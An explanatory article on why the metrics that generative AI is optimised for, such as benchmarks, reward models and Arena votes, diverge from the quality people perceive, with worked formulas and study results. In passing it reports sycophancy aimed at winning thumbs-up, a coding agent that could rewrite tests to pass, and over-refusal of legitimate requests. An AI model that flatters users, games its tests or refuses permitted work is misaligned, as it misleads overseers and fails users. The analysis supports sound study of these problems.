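# How the metrics that generative AI is optimised for diverge from the quality people perceive

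## What do developers optimise, and what do people notice?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, video, speech or computer code in answer to a request. Their developers cannot review everything these systems produce, so they rely on numerical scores. An internal metric is any score that a developer uses to train a model or to decide whether to release it, such as the share of maths problems solved or the rate of harmful answers. Many internal metrics are proxies, which measure one thing in place of a quality, such as helpfulness, that nobody can measure directly. Perceived quality is how good an output seems to the people who read, see, hear or use it.

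Scores and perceived quality often rise together. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training on a proxy is what made chatbots better to use in the first place. But a model can also score higher without seeming better to the people who use it. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, Keverenge (2026) reported that OpenAI's latest model had reached new benchmark highs, but that early testers complained about unproductive loops and confusing summaries. OpenAI attributed some of the complaints to reviewers having missed last-minute changes, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that more work remained on making the models "nice to work with", in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

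### Building the base model

Most commercial developers publish little about their training. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published nearly everything about its Olmo 3 language models, including their scores after each training stage, so their training is the easiest to follow from start to finish.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Drawing tokens this way is known as sampling, and raising a setting called the temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn.

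In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in raw text. The larger Olmo 3 model trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The score at this stage is cross-entropy, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.30 for one tenth. The formula does not measure the quality of the text. The developers then trained the model on 100 billion tokens richer in maths, code and questions with answers, and on another 100 billion that included many long documents.

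Ettinger and colleagues trained small trial models to choose between recipes for the data. Small models do little better than chance on many test questions, so the team measured how much probability each trial model gave to the correct answer, in bits per byte of answer text. They tested larger models on ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and grouped these benchmarks by checking which ones ranked 70 existing models in a similar order. The groups covered maths, code, two kinds of multiple-choice question, open question answering and filling gaps in code, but not style. There were trade-offs even among these scores. The long-document stage lowered the larger model's maths score from 69.7 to 61.4, but the team kept it because they wanted a model that could handle long documents.

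### Post-training

A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training, which comes after the model has learned from raw data, shapes how it answers. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example conversations and the score is again cross-entropy. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes one recipe for the earlier OLMo 2 model that counts only the tokens of the assistant's replies towards this score.

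Next comes preference data. A person, or another model standing in for one, sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Many developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts which output people would prefer. It gives each answer a single number r, and the usual loss for one pair is

log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)).

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 and the other 0, the loss is about 0.13. With the scores swapped, it is about 2.13, so training pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down. The formula in *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) has the two scores the other way round, which must be a slip, since it would teach the model to favour the rejected answer. *The Alignment Ceiling* reports that, on pairs held back from training, reward models typically pick the answer people chose at most 60 to 75 per cent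 of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, which are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a reward model or, for maths and code, from a program that checks the final answer or runs the tests. Commercial developers combine several sources. OpenAI's signals include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The weight on each signal shapes the resulting model, and OpenAI calls finding the right set of signals "a difficult question".

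Left alone, reinforcement learning will chase the score wherever it leads. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty, a term that charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. Training then maximises

reward − β × KL,

where KL measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities and β sets the price. The OLMo 2 recipe uses 0.01. The penalty limits how far the model drifts, but it is blind to direction, and a change that readers would welcome costs as much as an equally large one that they would hate. It is a guard against over-optimisation, which means pushing a proxy so far that the quality it stands for begins to fall. Another risk is mode collapse, the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few likely kinds.

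Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation learns from the pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The table covers the larger "Think" version, which reasons at length before it answers. The last column shows version 3.1, for which the team continued the reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300.

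| Benchmark | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | First release | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Exact instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

AlpacaEval, in the bottom row, differs from the rest. It uses an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares outputs in place of people, and is the table's closest measure of how pleasing the answers are. Preference training raised the AlpacaEval score by 9.5 points, while the score for following exact instructions fell slightly. Reinforcement learning then doubled the instruction score and erased the 9.5-point gain on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval changes are unlikely to be due to chance, because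 the average standard deviation across repeated runs of the same model was only about 1.2 points. The results don't show whether people would have liked the later answers less, because no person rated them.

### From a trained model to a released one

As of May 2025, OpenAI gives the fuller account of what happens between training and release. The company began with offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed prompts without live users. These covered maths, coding, chat and personality, and OpenAI describes them as a proxy for usefulness. Experienced staff also talked to each new model to see whether it felt right, which the company internally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI ran safety evaluations too. Those for direct harm from malicious users could stop a launch, while those for invented facts or deception mostly served to track progress.

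A candidate that passed the earlier checks went into an A/B test, which randomly gives live users one of two versions. OpenAI looked at thumbs up and thumbs down, choices between side-by-side answers, and how much people used each version. This was the only numerical check in the sequence that drew on ordinary users. But a thumbs up shows only that a user was pleased, and a model can get one through sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests.

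The last layer is the system prompt, the instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation. Editing it can change a model's tone or caution within hours, without retraining. The same model can therefore seem warm in one product and curt in another, and a benchmark score measured with one system prompt may not hold with another.

### Stability, safety and reusability

Most of the scores in this pipeline serve one of three targets. One is stability, which means consistency and freedom from errors across runs, video frames, utterances or releases. For synthetic speech, a developer can run the audio through speech recognition and count the wrong words. For video, software can measure how much an object changes between frames when it should stay the same. For a language model, the simplest method is to run the same test several times. Ettinger and colleagues did this with 14 models,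 running each three times. Scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and 0.2 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Even when a model's average score is steady, it may get different questions right each time.

Measuring safety requires both the rate at which a model gives harmful answers and the rate at which it refuses legitimate requests, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect record on harm. Meta's Llama 2 chat model became the stock example of refusing too much when it declined to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a safe completion rate, the share of test conversations in which the model's response and actions stay within the company's safety policies. It compares this with helpfulness on legitimate requests, and counts needless or judgmental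 caveats as faults along with refusals. The test conversations are deliberately difficult, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

Reusability is how easily other people, programs or projects can use an output again without rework. A program can easily score some parts of it, such as whether code passes its tests, or whether an answer has the required headings or stays under a word limit. It is much harder to measure whether the code fits the rest of a project or whether a colleague can extend a report later, and this may not become clear until months after the release decision.

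### What people notice

When people describe what is wrong with AI-generated text, they name different qualities from the ones developers optimise. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 19 experts, including writers, journalists, linguists and philosophers, to define "slop", the popular word for low-quality AI output. Nine definitions mentioned relevance, meaning whether the text fits what the reader asked for. Seven mentioned factual errors, seven repetition, six poor coherence, five wordiness, five a lack of substance for the length, and three tone.

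Factual accuracy is on the developers' list too, but much of what else people notice has no obvious place in a table like the one for Olmo 3, except within the chat score, and it would be hard to add. When three professional copy-editors marked up the same texts for Shaib and colleagues, they often highlighted the same passages but agreed little better than chance on whether a whole text was slop. Standard automatic text metrics failed to capture their preferences.

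Besides clarity, tone and fit to the request, perceived quality includes richness and distinctiveness. Richness is the amount of relevant detail, variation and expression within one output. A long answer can still lack richness, as the complaints about wordiness and thin substance suggest. Distinctiveness is how far an output differs from what the system gives for other requests, runs or users, so nobody can see it in a single answer. A student who asks for help with one essay may be delighted with the result, but a teacher who marks thirty can see that they all open the same way. Tests that grade one answer at a time also miss this repetition.

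### Three kinds of divergence

There are at least three possible reasons why people might like the output less when a score goes up, and they need different remedies.

A metric may measure the right quality badly. Suppose a developer wants clear explanations and scores clarity with a readability formula based on word and sentence length. The model learns to write short sentences and drops words like "because" and "unless" that show how the ideas are connected. The score improves, but the explanations become harder to follow. The developer needs a better measure of clarity, perhaps readers' answers to questions about what they have just read.

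Metrics may also leave out a quality altogether. A meal-planning service might check whether each recipe is safe to eat, stays within budget and loads correctly in the app. All three checks work, but subscribers get lentil soup every Tuesday and start to cancel. The score never included variety, so training did nothing to preserve it. In this case, developers can keep the existing metrics and add one for variety.

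In the hard case, the developer's goal conflicts with what users need. A bank may want its assistant to explain overdraft fees in the same words to every customer, so that its lawyers can approve the text once. But a retired accountant and a teenager with a first bank account would each be better served by an explanation written for them. A better metric would not help, because the bank can already measure sameness of wording without error. Wording cannot be both identical for everyone and fitted to each person, so someone has to decide how much of each to give up.

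These are easy to confuse, and apparent conflicts deserve particular suspicion. If one score rises while another falls within a model, a different model might still do better on both. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and is also more helpful on legitimate ones, so at least some of the earlier refusals were not necessary for safety.

The fall in Olmo 3's chat score could have any of the three explanations. The LLM judge may have marked down answers that people would have liked just as well. The rewards in the longer training covered general chat, but may have left out something that makes an answer pleasant to read. Or following instructions to the letter may make prose stiffer. The benchmark table can't show which explanation is right, but readers comparing answers from before and after the extra training, without knowing which was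 which, could at least rule out the first.

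## Why can a higher score come with worse output?

In a 1970s paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. The popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." came later. For example, readers may like answers with headings because writers who have organised their thoughts tend to use headings. If a developer then rewards headings, the model will put them even on a two-line answer.

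Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. As Lambert explains in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook, an overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model scores higher on new prompts too, so a developer can't detect the problem by scoring its answers to new prompts with the same metric.

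### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The regressional variant comes from noise. Suppose a writing assistant drafts many versions of an email and sends the one with the highest score, where the score is true quality plus random error. That draft probably scored highest partly because it was good and partly because it was lucky. If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, a draft that scores 2 points above average can be expected to have true quality only 1 point above average. Any inexact metric has this flaw, but on its own it only makes the gains in quality smaller than the gains in score, and a higher-scoring draft is still more likely to be better.

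In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes outputs beyond the range in which higher scores went with better quality, so quality can fall while the score rises. For example, a reward model might learn from answers of 50 to 300 words, among which the longer ones were usually better. It may then give its highest scores to answers of 2,000 words, although nobody compared answers of that length.

The causal variant arises when a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Knowledgeable answers tend to be long because their writers have more to say, but padding an ignorant answer adds no knowledge, even if the padded answer is of ordinary length. An experiment in *Better Call Reward* (2026) looks like an example. The researchers trained a legal-reasoning model with a reward for surface features of its answers. Every feature moved in the intended direction and the proxy reward rose from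 −0.5 to +1.7, but the true reward stayed around zero throughout.

The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. A coding agent that is rewarded for passing tests could similarly rewrite the tests.

### The over-optimisation curves

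Tracking how quality changes as a model is optimised would take a great many human comparisons at every stage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and they treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on most of those labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The team then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

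They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy scores change the model itself. For both methods, the team measured how far the output probabilities had moved from those of the starting model, using d = √KL, with KL in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The gold score rose and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. Two simple formulas fitted the gold curves:

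best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the gain wears off. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

For best-of-n, they calculated KL as log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this is an upper bound, so the true distances may be smaller. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which is a KL of 6.25 nats. If the formula is exact, this corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers.

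| Answers to choose from (n) | KL in nats | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

Four answers give more than half of the possible gain, and sixteen give about four fifths. The gain shrinks slowly after the peak, so with these numbers over-optimisation mostly wastes computing time. But with a worse proxy (β = 0.5), the gain would peak at six answers and disappear at about 150.

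Reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), but the same α and β can't be used in both formulas because Gao and colleagues fitted them separately for each method. Reinforcement learning also moved much further in KL for the same gain, so KL is a poor measure for comparing methods.

If noise were the only problem, the gold score would have kept rising, though more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant, because optimisation produced answers unlike those the proxies had learned from. In other experiments, they had seen models write very long answers when short ones would have been better. They thought their models were too weak for the adversarial variant and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. That warning matters more now because today's systems are far more capable than the GPT-3 models they studied.

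Larger proxies had a smaller β. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at about the same distance. The KL penalty stopped the model earlier on the same curve but didn't improve the curve, though this could depend on the training settings.

Developers can also collect fresh preferences and retrain the reward model during optimisation. If α and β stay the same in each round, splitting the distance d into k equal rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score. Two rounds add 0.69βd and four add 1.39βd, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise treats retraining as a way to slow over-optimisation, with diminishing returns.

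The main weakness of the design is the gold model, which is trained on people's choices. People sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, and the model learns to score such answers highly. The experiment measured proxies against the gold model, so it could not show how far the gold model's own scores were from what people want.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Output can also get worse under direct preference optimisation, even though it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested it and two similar methods on models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. The models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point, and Gao's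 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curves well. Models that were only weakly held to their starting point did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Correcting for length did not remove the rise and fall, so a bias towards long answers can't be the whole explanation. The largest model showed little or no decline under one of the three methods.

Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022) that comes closer to testing real people's preferences. They split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against one of the two. At first, the language model's answers also scored better on the other reward model, but after about 150,000 training samples the gains stopped carrying over. This test can still understate the problem, because any bias that runs through the whole dataset will affect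 both reward models.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget, or how far the developer lets the model move from its starting point. Once K passes roughly log M, moving further brings no real improvement and risks over-optimisation. More data helps only slowly. The largest dataset in their experiments had 500 times as many comparisons as the smallest (300,000 against 600), which raises √log M by only 40 per cent.

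With a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the predicted dependence on M explained about 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold score. Plain log M fit the data nearly as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. Aouad and colleagues did not test the rule with human preferences or by training a language model against the proxies.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n over-optimises when n is large, and that even with the best n it can fall short of what other methods guarantee. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, replaced average reward with win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer beats an ordinary one, and found that best-of-n is optimal on this measure when n is well chosen. Too large an n still does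 harm, but they give a variant that penalises answers the starting model was unlikely to write, and prove that this variant's performance does not decay as n grows.

### When each stage succeeds and the whole does not

Lambert and Calandra use the term "objective mismatch" for cases where one stage of post-training does well by its own measure without helping the next.

The term "objective mismatch" comes from an older branch of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict its surroundings and then uses the predictions to plan. The predictor with the best average accuracy does not always produce the best plans, because it may be wrong in the situations that matter most. Lambert and Calandra see a similar mistake in chatbot training, where engineers tend to treat a rising reward as proof of improvement and spend extra computing power looking for runs in which it rises steadily.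 They count verbosity, hedging and needless refusals among the results. In his textbook, Lambert is more careful about refusals, which he says also depend on the developer's guidelines for training data and on how the company deploys the model.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether a more accurate reward model trains a better story-writing model. The reward models were language models that judged pairs of stories, some reasoning in writing before choosing and others giving only a verdict. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the judges that reasoned agreed more often with a gold model at every size. But when the same judges supplied the preferences for training story-writing models, the verdict-only judges produced models with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. Even among the judges that reasoned, an earlier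 version with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better story-writing model than a later one with 82.3 per cent.

The two groups of judges were taught differently, and only one group reasoned, so the experiment does not show that reasoning is harmful. It also does not show which stories people would prefer. The gold model had learned from Reddit votes, and when the team used a different model to compare the best outputs of each kind in two of the settings, it chose those from writers trained by verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases. One of the high-scoring runs also showed clear mode collapse, with 94 per cent of its outputs sharing the same opening line.

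Raychev and colleagues also varied the coefficient that keeps the writing model close to its starting point. Of the five settings they tried, the loosest gave the highest gold rating and the tightest gave the lowest. Developers can therefore lose quality by optimising too little as well as too much.

### Accuracy against realism

All the cases so far involve a proxy that is wrong somewhere. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that two goals can conflict even when a developer measures both perfectly. They studied image restoration, in which software reconstructs a picture from a blurred, noisy or shrunken copy. Distortion is the average difference between the restored picture and the original. Perceptual quality, in their sense, is how closely restored pictures as a group resemble real pictures as a group. An ideal observer who has to say whether a picture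 is real or restored will be right with probability

½ + ½ × TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution and 1 if they have nothing in common.

A coin toss shows why the goals conflict. Suppose a coin is equally likely to land on +1 or −1, and a program must report the result without seeing it. If the program always answers 0, its squared error is always 1, and no other strategy has a lower average. But the coin never lands on 0, so an observer can always tell that the answer is fake. If the program guesses +1 or −1 at random, its answers look exactly like real results. Half are correct and half are off by 2, a squared error of 4, so the average is 2. If the program guesses half the time and otherwise answers 0, its average squared error is 1.5, and an observer shown real and fake results equally often can tell them apart 75 per cent of the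 time.

Restoring a photograph poses the same problem on a larger scale. Thousands of arrangements of hair may fit the same blurred copy. The average of them all has the lowest expected squared error, but it is a smooth smear that doesn't look like real hair.

Choosing the most probable original instead of the average doesn't help either. If a coin lands on heads 60 per cent of the time, a program that always predicts heads makes the fewest mistakes but never produces tails. Blau and Michaeli saw this effect when restoring noisy images of handwritten digits, a few of which were blank. As they added noise, the most probable restoration was blank more and more often.

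The theorem covers every measure of distortion. Near the limit of what is possible, any method that reduces average distortion must make its output easier to tell from the real thing. The last small gain in accuracy causes the largest loss of realism, and vice versa. For squared error, the best fully realistic method never has more than twice the minimum error, and the coin example reaches that limit. A program can be fully realistic and stay within the limit by picking at random among the possible originals, each in proportion to its probability.

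Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 programs that enlarge pictures fourfold. None combined the lowest distortion with the best realism. Among the programs closest to the limit, those with less distortion looked less natural. Programs further from the limit could have improved on both, so a developer can't blame the theorem for a poor program. The theorem applies only where the damaged copy leaves some doubt about the original.

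*An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how the same idea extends to compression, where the number of bits available becomes a third constraint alongside accuracy and realism. But most requests to a chatbot have no original to recover, so for them the theorem is only an analogy. Realism is also different from usefulness. A doctor reading a scan would rather have a blur than a sharp, convincing detail that the software made up.

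### From possible to actual

Lambert calls over-optimisation unavoidable when a learned model supplies the reward. The mathematics gives less cause for pessimism, because much depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers a simple case in which the score is true quality plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. If very large errors are more common than outputs of very high quality, the law can become strong, meaning that among the top-scoring outputs, a higher score goes with lower quality.

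Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a similar divide for training with a KL penalty. If huge errors in the reward are rare enough, and errors are independent of quality, true quality keeps rising without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty. If huge errors are too common, a model can get an enormous reward from a few wildly overrated outputs while being no better on average than when it started. The KL penalty does little to prevent this because those outputs are such a small share of the total. The scores of two open reward models mostly suggested that huge errors were rare, but the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of quality, so even these models may not meet the conditions for quality to keep rising.

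An imperfect proxy can still be worth using. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves what it calls Goldilocks' law, which states that even a proxy that carries little information about the true goal can improve on the status quo if the system optimising it is limited enough. A developer who knows only that a reward model is flawed can't tell whether more training will help or hurt. To find out, the developer needs people to rate the product's outputs at several stages of training.

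Some gaps arise because nobody measured a quality, rather than because the model over-optimised a measure. The meal-planning service that served lentil soup every Tuesday, for example, had no measure of variety. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) treats each quality as a direction in space. A single score steers the model along one line and leaves every direction at right angles to it uncontrolled. A bigger reward model has the same problem because it still produces one number. An uncontrolled quality may get worse, improve or stay the same, and the only way to find out is to measure it.

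Olmo 3's chat score could have fallen during reinforcement learning because the reward left out chat quality, although on a chart this would look much like the falling part of a Gao curve. One way to distinguish the two is to add the missing quality to the reward and train again. If the chat score recovers and the maths and instruction scores hold up, the omission was the problem. If the other scores drop, the qualities may conflict, or the new term may itself be a bad proxy.

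## How is perceived quality measured?

Researchers can measure perceived quality only by asking people or watching what they do, and the result depends heavily on the method. The same speech system can score above 4 out of 5 in one test and about 3 in another. When people vote on chatbot answers, they may prefer one because it is longer.

### Rating scales

The simplest method is to ask people to rate quality on a numerical scale. Speech researchers usually use the mean opinion score (MOS). Listeners rate one recording at a time from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), as *TTSDS2* (2025) describes, and researchers average the ratings.

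Some listeners rate more harshly than others. Suppose one listener's ratings average 2.6 on recordings that everyone else rates at 3.2. The correction in *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) estimates the bias as −0.6 and adds 0.6 to each of that listener's ratings. Ratings can also differ between groups. In the data behind *MOS-Bias* (2026), men's ratings averaged about 0.1 points higher than women's for both male and female voices, so the score shifts slightly with the mix of listeners.

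The other recordings in the test matter far more, because people tend to use the whole scale whatever they hear. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started with 187 systems that listeners had rated together, and asked new listeners to rate only the best of them. In the original test, nobody gave a 1 to any recording from the top 11 systems, five of which were real human speech. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s, and one system's average fell by 1.28 points. But the narrower test separated similar systems better, with statistically significant differences between 25 of the 55 possible pairs, up from 2 in the original test.

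Scores from different tests are therefore not comparable. The speech system Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 when its developers introduced it in 2018 and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Stronger competing systems in the later test may explain part of the drop, though Cooper and Yamagishi point out that the tests also differed in their listeners, sentences and settings. In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025), Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues tell reviewers that a single MOS means nothing on its own. They also warn that the best systems now score so close to the top of the scale that the basic test barely separates them.

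One remedy, used in *MUSHRA-1S* (2025), is to have listeners judge each system against the same reference recordings. This should make a system's score depend less on the other systems in the test. Another remedy is to play listeners two recordings and ask how much better or worse one sounds than the other, from −3 to +3.

### Blind comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

The best-known comparison test for chatbots is Chatbot Arena, a public website since renamed LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena reported more than 5 million votes by February 2026.

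Voters on the site compare two models, but they can also judge that "both are bad", so its records show whether comparative or absolute judgements are steadier. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the voting took place, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. The same voters became harsher over time, so changes in who was voting can't fully explain the rise. A company could therefore see satisfaction ratings fall for a product it has not changed. It can correct for this by keeping some old, unchanged models in the test and subtracting the drift in their ratings.

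The Bradley–Terry model turns votes into a ranking. Each model has a single score s, and the probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)).

Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Reward models rest on the same formula, since their usual training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, with two answers in place of two models. Leaderboards usually convert the scores into Elo points, a scale from chess:

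A's lead in points = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P)).

If A wins 60 per cent of the time, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.176, so A leads by about 70 points.

That lead may be less certain than it looks. With 200 comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 53 to 67 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of 22 to 121 points. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many comparisons. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, submitted two identical copies of one model to the site without saying so. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena now publishes a range of plausible ranks beside each model's rank.

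Giving each model a single score also assumes that two models' results against other models predict how they would do against each other. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that this assumption fails for closely related models. The larger Llama 3 model won 64.7 per cent of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller one, a lead of 105 Elo points, but their results against shared opponents implied 60.3 per cent, or 73 points. Between versions of the same model, the gap in log-odds was typically 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted, probably because voters who see two similar answers decide on the few details that differ. Comparing two versions directly is therefore a better way to find out whether the new one beats the old one.

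### What sways a vote

Many voters like long, neatly formatted answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimated how much this affects the ranking by adding style to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the effect of that difference on votes. For length, z is the difference between the two lengths, divided by their sum. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives a z of 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. The team also counted headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. With this adjustment, which LMArena calls style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

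Style control can also overcorrect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational, and that a step-by-step explanation may be both longer and better. In that case, the formula removes credit for detail that readers value.

When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it reported that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1417 on LMArena, enough for second place, in an announcement reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the votes and the answers. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena complained that Meta should have said more clearly that it had customised this version to suit human preferences. With style control, the experimental version dropped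 to fifth. The standard version ranked 32nd.

Style control explained only a small part of the gap between the two versions, perhaps because it adjusts only for the features in its formula. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes adding emoji and emotional tone, which the original formula left out. Selection may also have raised the experimental version's score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta models on the site shortly before the launch, and a developer who can test many versions and publish the best score will benefit partly from luck. Some of Singh's team work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the test with identical copies shows how easily luck can change a score. Visitors preferred the experimental answers when they voted, but those votes were a poor guide to the model that Meta released.

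Voters also overlook mistakes. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and LLM judges to compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A confident tone could mislead people similarly, since readers who can't check a claim have little else to judge it by. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities improved the LLM judges' evaluations but made no significant difference for the crowd workers, so asking people about accuracy separately doesn't replace fact-checking.

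Experts judge answers more reliably than ordinary voters, but they also disagree with each other. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, reports that voters agreed with experts 72 to 83 per cent of the time. Pairs of experts agreed with each other 79.4 per cent of the time in one set of comparisons and 89.8 per cent in the other. The paper attributes the gap mainly to voters making mistakes and missing factual errors. The remaining disagreement between experts may reflect differences in taste, which disappear when votes are averaged. If half of the readers love a playful answer and the other half hate it, its win rate is 50 per cent, the same as if no one had a preference.

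### Experts, everyday use and later regrets

In expert critique, a specialist marks the weak passages in an answer and names each fault, so the developer learns what to fix, which isn't possible from a vote alone. But critique may be more useful for finding faults than for ranking models, since the copy-editors who looked for "slop" agreed more on individual passages than on whole texts.

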